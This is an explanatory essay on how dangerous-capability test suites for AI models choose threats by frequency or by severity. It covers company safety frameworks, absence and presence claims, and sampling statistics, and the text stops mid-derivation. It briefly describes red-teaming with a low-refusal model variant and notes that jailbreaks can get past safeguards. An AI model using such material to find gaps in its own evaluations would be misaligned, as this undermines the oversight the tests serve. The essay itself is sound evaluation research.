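# Should dangerous capability tests sample threats by frequency or by severity?

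## Test items, threats and the claims made from them

A dangerous capability test suite is a set of questions, tasks or experiments that test whether an AI model could help people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these suites before releasing a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. No suite can cover every possible misuse, so its makers choose which to include, and how they choose can determine the conclusion before the model is tested.

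Suppose two teams each write a suite of 100 test items and run it on the same model. The first team picks the most common attacks from records of real ones, such as phishing emails, stolen passwords and off-the-shelf ransomware. The second asks specialists for the worst attacks they can describe, and gets engineered pathogens and sabotage of a power grid. The model might be able to carry out nearly all of the common attacks and almost none of the extreme ones. The first team would then report that the model is dangerous and the second that it is harmless, even if both scored it correctly. The verdicts could swap for a model that is strong in biology and poor at deception.

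Published tests do disagree in this way. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The benchmarks covered different risks, from carrying out harmful requests to obeying instructions hidden in web pages. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.10, which chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.94). Four rankings are few, the benchmarks differ in scoring and environment as well as in their items, and they measure how agents behave rather than what they are able to do. Still, anyone who had seen only one of the four would have had a clear ranking of the models by safety.

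### What a suite contains

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines a suite as a collection of evaluations that should help with one specific decision about risk. Each question, task or scenario in a suite is an item. The items measure dangerous capability, which *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether that ability leads to harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

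*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on causing harm. A bottleneck is a step hard enough to stop most attackers. An impressive skill at a step where attackers never got stuck adds little danger.

Suites come in a few common forms. Question sets are the cheapest. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could aid biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Human trials, or uplift trials, compare people who have the model with people who do not. Developers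 also use red teaming, in which experts probe the model as attackers would. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), an account of practice among the large AI developers, describes red teaming and human trials as slower than automated tests but closer to real risk. A question set can hold hundreds of items, while a laboratory trial may test one procedure, so a poor choice of threat weakens a trial far more.

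### How an item gets in

Writing a test item starts with defining the threat domain, the full set of misuses about which the suite should support conclusions. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and worries that software developers employed at power plants or waterworks might use it to attack their own workplace. These attackers can already program and don't need to scout the target from outside, so the suite doesn't need to test either skill. The remaining skill to test is moving from one machine to another inside the network, and the official might set the danger threshold at code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

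Test makers cannot draw items directly from a domain, so they need a sampling frame, which is an actual list or dataset of threats, such as a database of past incidents or the notes of an expert workshop. A threat missing from the frame cannot enter the suite. Coverage is the share of the domain that a suite or catalogue represents, and for many domains nobody knows it. Gekker and colleagues concede that a suite containing every software vulnerability is impractical because vulnerabilities are so numerous and varied. They leave open how a test maker could verify that a model which fails every tested item of some type would also fail the untested items of that type.

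*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models of all kinds and treated the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In 55.2% of the benchmarks, the makers had, at least in part, mapped out a task space and deliberately picked items from it. In 46.2%, they had filtered a larger set by stated rules. Only 17.1% involved any random selection, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Deliberately picked items can be very good ones, but the score then measures performance on those items, and extending it to the rest of the domain requires a separate argument.

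The choice of items also affects the headline score, in a way that is easy to miss. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify their scale. When every item counts for one point, the number of items on a threat determines its weight in the result, whether or not anyone intended it, so a suite with forty items on phishing and two on pathogens gives phishing twenty times the weight.

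### Frequency, severity and uplift

Frequency, or prevalence, is how often people attempt a kind of misuse, or how often observers record it, in a given period. The attempted and recorded rates can differ widely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor collects media reports, so the rise reflects changes in press attention and in how it collects them, as well as real growth.

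Severity is how much harm one successful misuse would do. It ranges from a few hours of lost time to mass death, and some laws and company policies set a level that counts as catastrophic.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the other tools available, but organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the change in performance between versions of a model. The comparison with other tools is what matters for misuse, and most test items omit it. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions about explosives has shown knowledge, but if a search engine yields the same 90 answers, uplift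 on those questions is close to zero.

None of these quantities determines the others. Criminals constantly try stolen passwords on other websites, but simple scripts are enough for this, so a capable model may add nothing to one of the most common attacks. Recreating a virus from its genetic sequence is very rare as a crime, yet a CSIS guide reports a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for it, compared with people who had only the internet. The same guide reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work. So uplift varies with the step tested, even within one threat. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, with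 results ranging from no significant uplift to a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy, but the trials used different tasks, models and participants.

People also easily mistake difficulty for severity. The CSIS guide uses the image of an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate's height represents how hard the harmful outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be, so very hard items alone don't make a test suite a worst-case suite.

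### Five kinds of claim

People cite a test suite's main score to support quite different claims. An everyday example, a lock-picking kit sold in a hardware shop, can illustrate each of them.

| Claim | What it asserts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model can give real help with at least one severe threat | This kit opens at least one kind of safe |
| Absence | The model gives no meaningful help with any threat in a named class | This kit opens no safe sold in the country |
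| Total-harm | Releasing the model would change expected harm from misuse by a stated amount | Selling the kit here would add $50,000 a year to burglary losses |
| Comparison | One model is more dangerous than another, or than its predecessor | The new kit opens more locks than the old one |
| Priority | Defences or safeguards should go to one threat before others | Householders should replace back-door locks before they buy safes |

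One convincing success establishes a presence claim, but an absence claim has to hold for every threat in the class, including those that nobody wrote an item for. Test makers now largely admit that this is difficult. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not exclude that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

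Comparison claims are more modest and are often used in practice. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the open release of a coding model unlikely to add to catastrophic chemical or biological risk because the model was no more capable than other open models. This reasoning depends on the test items, since two models can score alike on general science while one is better at a narrow skill that matters for weapons, a possibility that the Frontier Model Forum itself raises.

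A claim about total harm requires far more information than a test suite provides. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an example from outside the field of weapons, a rough estimate that copyright violations by a model on a medium-sized platform would cost about $10,000 a year. Only one of the five factors in their calculation, a failure rate of 0.6%, comes from a benchmark. The other four are estimates of how common the relevant requests are, how often violations lead to legal action, how many queries the platform handles and how much courts award.

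Priority claims also rely on frequency and severity, though often without numbers. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. It recommends a quick response to frequent, localised harms, and dangerous capability tests before release for urgent risks whose effects could be wide and hard to reverse. It sets no thresholds for urgency or consequences.

### The case for each side

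A frequency-based suite chooses or weights its items by how common the threats are. Its defenders want tests tied to what attackers do, and anyone with access to incident records can check this by comparing the mix of items with the mix of attacks. Research on AI safety tests in general supports this approach. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, reports the concern that lists of risks derived from theory or regulation miss failures that turn up in deployed systems. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed only five benchmark developers and concluded that tests should be built into the settings where people use the models. Yu and colleagues found that one model refused over 80% of harmful requests in each of four categories, but the estimated rates of harmful exchanges differed by orders of magnitude across those categories once they allowed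 for how often users make such requests. The approach's weak point is its data, since Bengio and colleagues find that AI-aided fraud and blackmail are well documented as events but that there is little systematic evidence on how common they are.

A worst-case suite consists of items that experts choose because the harm would be extreme. The argument for it is that rare events may account for much of the total harm and leave no record until it is too late to test for them. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues on this ground that evaluations should take place before deployment and put large-scale harms first, such as outbreaks that could grow into pandemics. Incident counts are not much help here, since the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mostly from capability tests and expert judgement. The objection to worst-case suites is that there is no outside record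 to check the experts' list against. If ten items concern engineered viruses, that may reflect a real concentration of danger or only the number of virologists among the experts.

A stratified suite divides threats into classes and draws a planned number of items from each. For example, it might include 25 items each on consumer fraud, attacks on company networks, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. The rare class then has enough items to be scored separately, which a purely frequency-based draw would seldom provide, and the common classes keep their link to observed attacks. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling for benchmarks generally. Stratifying does not settle the dispute over frequency and severity, because somebody still has to draw the boundaries between classes and set the quotas. The dispute also returns when scores are averaged, because a model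 that solves every fraud item and no biological ones gets the same average over those two classes as a model with the opposite results.

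## What laws and safety frameworks ask the tests to show

Companies and lawmakers have taken positions on frequency and severity, mostly without using those words. The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that list the risks a company tests for, the level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, and the people who decide whether a model has reached it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that build on such frameworks. These frameworks and laws are good evidence of what the tests have to establish, but not of whether any test succeeds.

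### How a risk gets onto the list

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research). The text dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still classifying a new model by the framework's thresholds. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

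- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
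- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

None of OpenAI's five criteria concerns how often anyone attempts the misuse. A risk can count as plausible if there is a pathway to harm, even if there is no known case. OpenAI defends this choice in a footnote. It calls past deployments an important source of information on existing risks but adds that some safeguards have to address harms that have never occurred.

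A phishing email that empties one person's bank account is a common crime, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria. The pathway to harm is obvious and a test would be easy to write. But the loss is tiny by this standard, criminals could already do it in 2021, and a bank can often refund the money. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms through other safety work. In effect, the criteria set priorities among threats before any testing begins.

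A threat doesn't qualify on severity alone either. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and partly because an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. Requiring threats to be measurable favours those for which a company can write good tests, and these may not be the most dangerous.

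The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society had to provide part of the answer but objected that persuasion was no longer even a research topic.

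The subject has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in 2026 to meet its legal obligations. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI says that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release, and it describes its approach as exploratory. So manipulation is now formally part of the threat domain, though few test items cover it.

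### Where the severity line falls

The governance framework also sets a much lower bar for severity. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI wrote this definition to serve both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which concerns "catastrophic risk", and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns "systemic risk". Developers can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act.

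An attack that killed 300 people would thus count under OpenAI's governance framework but not under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the threshold at "thousands" of deaths. The two thresholds for economic damage differ by a factor of more than 100. When it announced the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A test maker who worked only from the Preparedness Framework could leave out attacks that the legal definition covers.

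Even the lower threshold excludes most common misuse, because it applies to a "single incident". Suppose AI-written scams cost 500,000 people $4,000 each over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the financial threshold, but each scam is far below it. Unless a regulator treated the whole wave as one incident, the loss wouldn't count. A frequency-based suite would rank these scams first.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives no general figure for catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions like California's in separate documents. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy does set a benchmark of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

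The laws and the company policies draw on each other, so their agreement about where the line belongs is weaker evidence than it looks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027) and the EU AI Act. Companies now write new frameworks to comply with those laws. If the early frameworks omitted a threat, the laws may omit it as a result.

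### What a model has to be able to do

Once a risk is on the list, the company needs a threshold, which describes the capability that would make the risk real. OpenAI has two, called "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

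In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

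Frequency matters at the High level, where OpenAI describes the danger as a greater volume of existing attacks and, for biology, a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terror events with known agents. Ordinary ransomware is therefore a sensible test item for checking whether a model could run thousands of such attacks unaided. Records of common attacks would help evaluators choose such items, even under a framework that covers only severe risks.

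Severity also affects which tests get priority within a category. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological attacks could be worse, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the combined category. This saves effort, but if a model is better at chemistry than at biology, the biological tests might miss its chemical capabilities.

Anthropic sets its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the attacker's skill. A model crosses the lower one if it would significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then use such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it if such a team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds,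 to develop and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic's other two thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks as one of its three categories, so two test suites that each followed their company's policy exactly would sample different domains.

### More dangerous than what?

Each of these thresholds depends on a comparison with a baseline, and the baselines differ. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. According to CSIS, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, uses marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has.

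Two developers with identical data could report a large danger or a negligible one, depending on the baseline each chooses. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 30% with AI models already on the market, and 32% with a new model. The new model provides 27 percentage points of uplift over the 2021 tools but only two over the models already on the market.

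A marginal baseline is the better guide to what a single release would change, if the older models will stay available. But it can miss a gradual increase. If ten releases in a row each added three points to the success rate, each would look harmless compared with the last, even though the rate would have risen by 30 points. A fixed baseline measures the accumulated change, but not whether holding back one model would help.

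Both companies allow, with restrictions, the argument that a decision adds little to the risk others have already created. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. At Anthropic, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision that rests largely on such an argument. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

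The marginal question, as CSIS describes it, is not limited to catastrophes. CSIS asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the attacker, the resources the attacker already has and the bottleneck the model weakens. An evaluator could do this for romance scams as easily as for pathogens. Of the approaches here, NIST's is the most neutral between frequency and severity, so it doesn't help a test maker choose between them.

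### Absence claims on presence evidence

The requirements fall under different kinds of claim, and a single policy can contain several.

| Requirement | What someone has to show | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tracking a category | This risk deserves close testing and others do not | Priority |
| OpenAI: finding that a model is High or Critical | The model has at least one of the listed capabilities | Presence |
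| OpenAI: finding that a model is below High | The model has none of the listed capabilities | Absence |
| Anthropic: "strong argument" for safety | Attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Absence, for the model and its safeguards together |
| Anthropic: marginal risk analysis | The model's risk is relatively low, given the other AI systems in use | Comparison |
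| OpenAI: accepting the remaining risk | The scale and probability of harm are acceptable | Total-harm, but with no stated amount |
| NIST's guidance, as CSIS describes it | How much risk the model adds to existing tools | Comparison, or total-harm if someone puts a figure on it |

SB 53 is missing from the table because it largely adopts whatever claims a company has already made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. What would count as a violation remains legally unclear. The figures in the legal definitions determine which harms are in scope but don't set a pass mark for any test.

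The mismatch between claim and evidence is clearest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Every model it covers goes through automated tests with warning levels set in advance. If the model scores below those levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. But OpenAI also regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The tests can therefore prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

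OpenAI narrows the gap by testing as a determined attacker would, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. These measures help reveal what the model can do on the items in the test suite, but they don't help with threats that no item covers.

One kind of test can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability without covering every threat. OpenAI points out in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, though passing them doesn't prove that the model has it. Such a test works if it covers a skill that every attack in the class needs. A model that can't find a known flaw in a simple program is very unlikely to find unknown flaws in a hardened one, so failing the simple test is evidence that it can't carry out a whole range of attacks. This holds only if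 those attacks really do require the skill and the model did its best on the test. As models improve, they pass more of these easy tests, which then stop being informative.

OpenAI ran into this limit in 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, so the absence claim failed. More tests gave it enough evidence for a presence claim, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had already tightened security and monitoring for Astra before this second finding, which fits its stated practice of sometimes treating a model as over the threshold when it can't show otherwise.

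That practice puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it only works if a test has raised a doubt. Astra did well on cybersecurity tests, so people worried about cybersecurity. If no test item covers a capability, there will be no worrying result, and people can easily mistake that for evidence of safety.

Anthropic has changed the absence claim itself. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is a claim about the model alone. The current policy recommends that developers of models past the lower weapons threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. This allows a model to be capable of helping with a weapon, as long as its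 safeguards prevent it from doing so. The tests then have to sample jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse) as well as threats, and nobody has a complete list of either.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

In a December 2025 assessment for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues want this stated as a probability and a severity of harm, but the frameworks tended to rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

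A tolerance of that kind would be a limit on total harm, and it would force a company to consider frequency, because estimating the probability of an attack requires estimating how often people will attempt it. Stelling and colleagues also favor a tolerance because, without one, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily see when standards slip.

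Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This may matter more than the missing numbers when a company claims that a risk is absent, because searching only within categories fixed in advance can at best show that a model is safe in those categories.

The scores reflect what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then.

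The companies have serious reasons to prefer judgement to fixed numbers. When Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that such tests can miss emerging risks or raise alarms when a model is still well short of being dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also gave up a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. OpenAI likewise weighs test scores together with other evidence, such as the soundness of the test's method. It has since moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it called them an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

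Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet. That is a fair excuse for not giving a precise probability, but not for failing to say which threats a test suite covers and how its makers chose them, since a company can write that down today.

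Somebody outside the company also needs to check its judgement, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero on internal audit. Some of this is changing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic now has to publish its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, as part of a risk report every three to six months. Outside review of a report is mandatory only when the oversight trust requests it, or when the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from its public version.

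## What sampling theory says about frequency and severity

Survey statisticians have long studied how to learn about a large population from a few of its members. A developer faces the same problem when it wants to explain how its test items represent a threat domain. Statisticians have formulas for choosing the members and for estimating how wrong the answer may be, but the developer first has to define the quantity to estimate. For misuse, an obvious candidate is the harm a model adds in a year.

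### Added harm

The harm a model adds through one threat is the product of three numbers: how many times a year people attempt it, how much harm one success does, and how much the model raises the probability that an attempt succeeds. Adding this up over all threats gives

$$H = \sum_i a_i \, h_i \, (p_i - p_i^0)$$

where $a_i$ is the number of attempts at threat $i$ (its frequency), $h_i$ is the harm per success (its severity), and $p_i$ and $p_i^0$ are the probabilities of success with and without the model. The difference in brackets is uplift, measured as a rise in the success rate. Because the terms multiply, a threat with no uplift contributes nothing, however common or severe it is.

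*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses almost the same formula for a single threat, the synthesis of a pathogen that could start a pandemic. It combines the expected number of attempts, the expected damage per success and a probability of success that depends on how long the attacker works at it. The uplift is the difference in risk with and without the AI assistant. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. Capability tests inform only the success probabilities in these formulas. The safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it leaves out any new attackers whom a better tool attracts.

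In the following invented example, one unit of harm is the loss from a typical successful fraud. Nobody succeeds at anything without the model, so the rise in success equals the success rate with the model.

| Class of threat | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Rise in success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9,900 | 1 | 0.10 | 990 |
| Intrusion into networks | 99 | 100 | 0.05 | 495 |
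| Mass-casualty attack | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| All three | 10,000 | | | 2,485 |

Fraud makes up 99% of the attempts, but the single mass-casualty attempt accounts for 40% of the added harm. How accurately could a 100-item suite estimate the figure of 2,485 if each item stands for one attempt at which the model either succeeds or fails?

### Drawing items by frequency

In simple random sampling, every member of the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. Here the frame would be a very long list of possible attempts, with the three classes in the same proportions as in real life. The test maker draws $n$ of them, records the harm $y_i$ that results from each (zero if the model fails), takes the average and multiplies it by the number of attempts in a year, $N$:

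$$\hat H = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is $N s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ measures how widely harm varies from one attempt to the next. The precision of an average depends largely on how many units are in the sample, and much less on what share of the population they make up. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, describes this as an early discovery of the field. So 100 items could in principle represent millions of attacks.

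In the example they can't, because harm varies so much. A suite of 100 items drawn this way contains about 99 fraud items and one intrusion. The chance that it contains no mass-casualty item is $0.9999^{100}$, or 99%. The standard error is about 100,000, 40 times the quantity the test maker wants to know.

The team running the suite would probably not notice. Each item represents 100 attempts, so one success on a mass-casualty item would add 10 million to the estimate, but this happens in only about one suite in 10,000. In about 95 suites out of 100, the model succeeds only at fraud, and the estimate comes out near 990. The team would then calculate a standard error of about 300, because no attempt in its results did more than one unit of harm. It would report added harm of 1,000, give or take 300, when the true figure is 2,485. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the rare enormous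 overestimates balance the usual underestimates over many repetitions, but this doesn't help a team that runs only one suite.

A suite large enough to fix the method would be unrealistically expensive. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation, that estimating the probability of a rare event to within about 10% takes roughly 100 divided by that probability in samples. In the example, a successful mass-casualty attack occurs once in a million attempts, so the suite would need 100 million items.

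### What a score of zero allows

A second team might instead draw all 100 items from the mass-casualty class. If the model succeeds at 1% of such attempts, it has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of failing all 100 items. The team would then have to decide what to conclude from seeing no successes.

Doctors have the same difficulty with complications that haven't happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, responded to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended a rule, which they credit to Hanley, that if an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is $3/n$. If the true probability is $u$, the probability of $n$ cases in a row without the event is $(1-u)^n$, which falls to 5% when $u$ is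 about $3/n$. With any larger $u$, a record with no events would have less than a 5% chance, so the interval excludes it. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. By the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

For the second team, a score of zero is therefore consistent with a rise in success of up to about 3%. At one attempt a year and 100,000 units of harm per success, a rise of that size would add 3,000 units of harm, more than the true total for all three classes. The suite also does not measure the 1,485 units from fraud and intrusion. To bring the limit for mass-casualty attacks below the 990 units from fraud, the team would need just over 300 items, and the model would have to fail every one.

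Developers often use low scores as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says that dangerous capability tests are typically used to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capabilities. By itself, a run of $n$ failures can support this argument only with an upper bound of $3/n$ on the model's success rate. Any stronger claim needs another premise, such as that every attack in the class requires the skill the model failed to show.

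Even the bound assumes independent random draws. A hundred rewordings of one scenario are closer to a single item, because whatever makes the model fail in one version will probably make it fail in the others. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, the paper that founded modern survey sampling, Neyman (1934) compares sampling a few large units to staking £100 on a single bet. A gambler who split the same money into a hundred separate bets would almost certainly win or lose no more than £15 or £20. By this reasoning, a laboratory trial of one procedure is a sample of one from the procedures an attacker might try, however many participants the trial has.

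### Unequal chances and reweighting

Test makers don't have to choose between these extremes. They can give severe threats a better chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a lesson from a statistics course, explains this with a survey of job openings in a city. Most firms are small, so a simple random sample consists mostly of small firms, although a few large ones have a great influence on the total. Giving large firms a higher chance of selection improves the estimate. The plain average of the sample is then too high, because large firms are over-represented, and the statistician corrects it by dividing each result by the chance that the sample would include it:

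$$\hat H = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who derived it in 1952, and $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of unit $i$. If an attack had a 1 in 50 chance of entering the suite, its result counts 50 times. Strief and Meeden explain in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that such a weight is usually thought of as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents. The correction works for any inclusion probabilities, as long as the test maker knows them and none is zero.

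The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is right on average, but individual estimates can be far off. In a Penn State example, three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. Drawing twice with unequal chances gives estimates from 17 to 55, depending on which farms are drawn, and the average over all possible draws is exactly 42.

Estimates vary least when the sampling probabilities are proportional to the quantity of interest. Nobody knows that quantity in advance, so Penn State recommends using a known quantity that roughly tracks it. For misuse, one candidate is the number of attempts multiplied by the harm per success, which is the total harm if every attempt succeeded. In the example, this is 9,900 for fraud, 9,900 for intrusion and 100,000 for mass-casualty attacks. A suite of 100 items drawn in these proportions would contain about 8 items on fraud, 8 on intrusion and 84 on mass-casualty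 attacks. The standard error falls from about 100,000 to about 1,700.

Under that design every success carries the same weight, so the estimated added harm is the share of items at which the model succeeds, multiplied by 119,800. A simple pass rate, which most safety benchmarks rely on, is therefore a sound measure of added harm if the test makers drew their items in proportion to the harm at stake, but not if they drew them another way and didn't reweight.

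Importance sampling applies the same correction to probability distributions, and engineers use it for simulations of rare events such as blackouts. If $p$ is the distribution of attacks in the world and $q$ is the distribution from which the test maker samples, each result $f(x)$ gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

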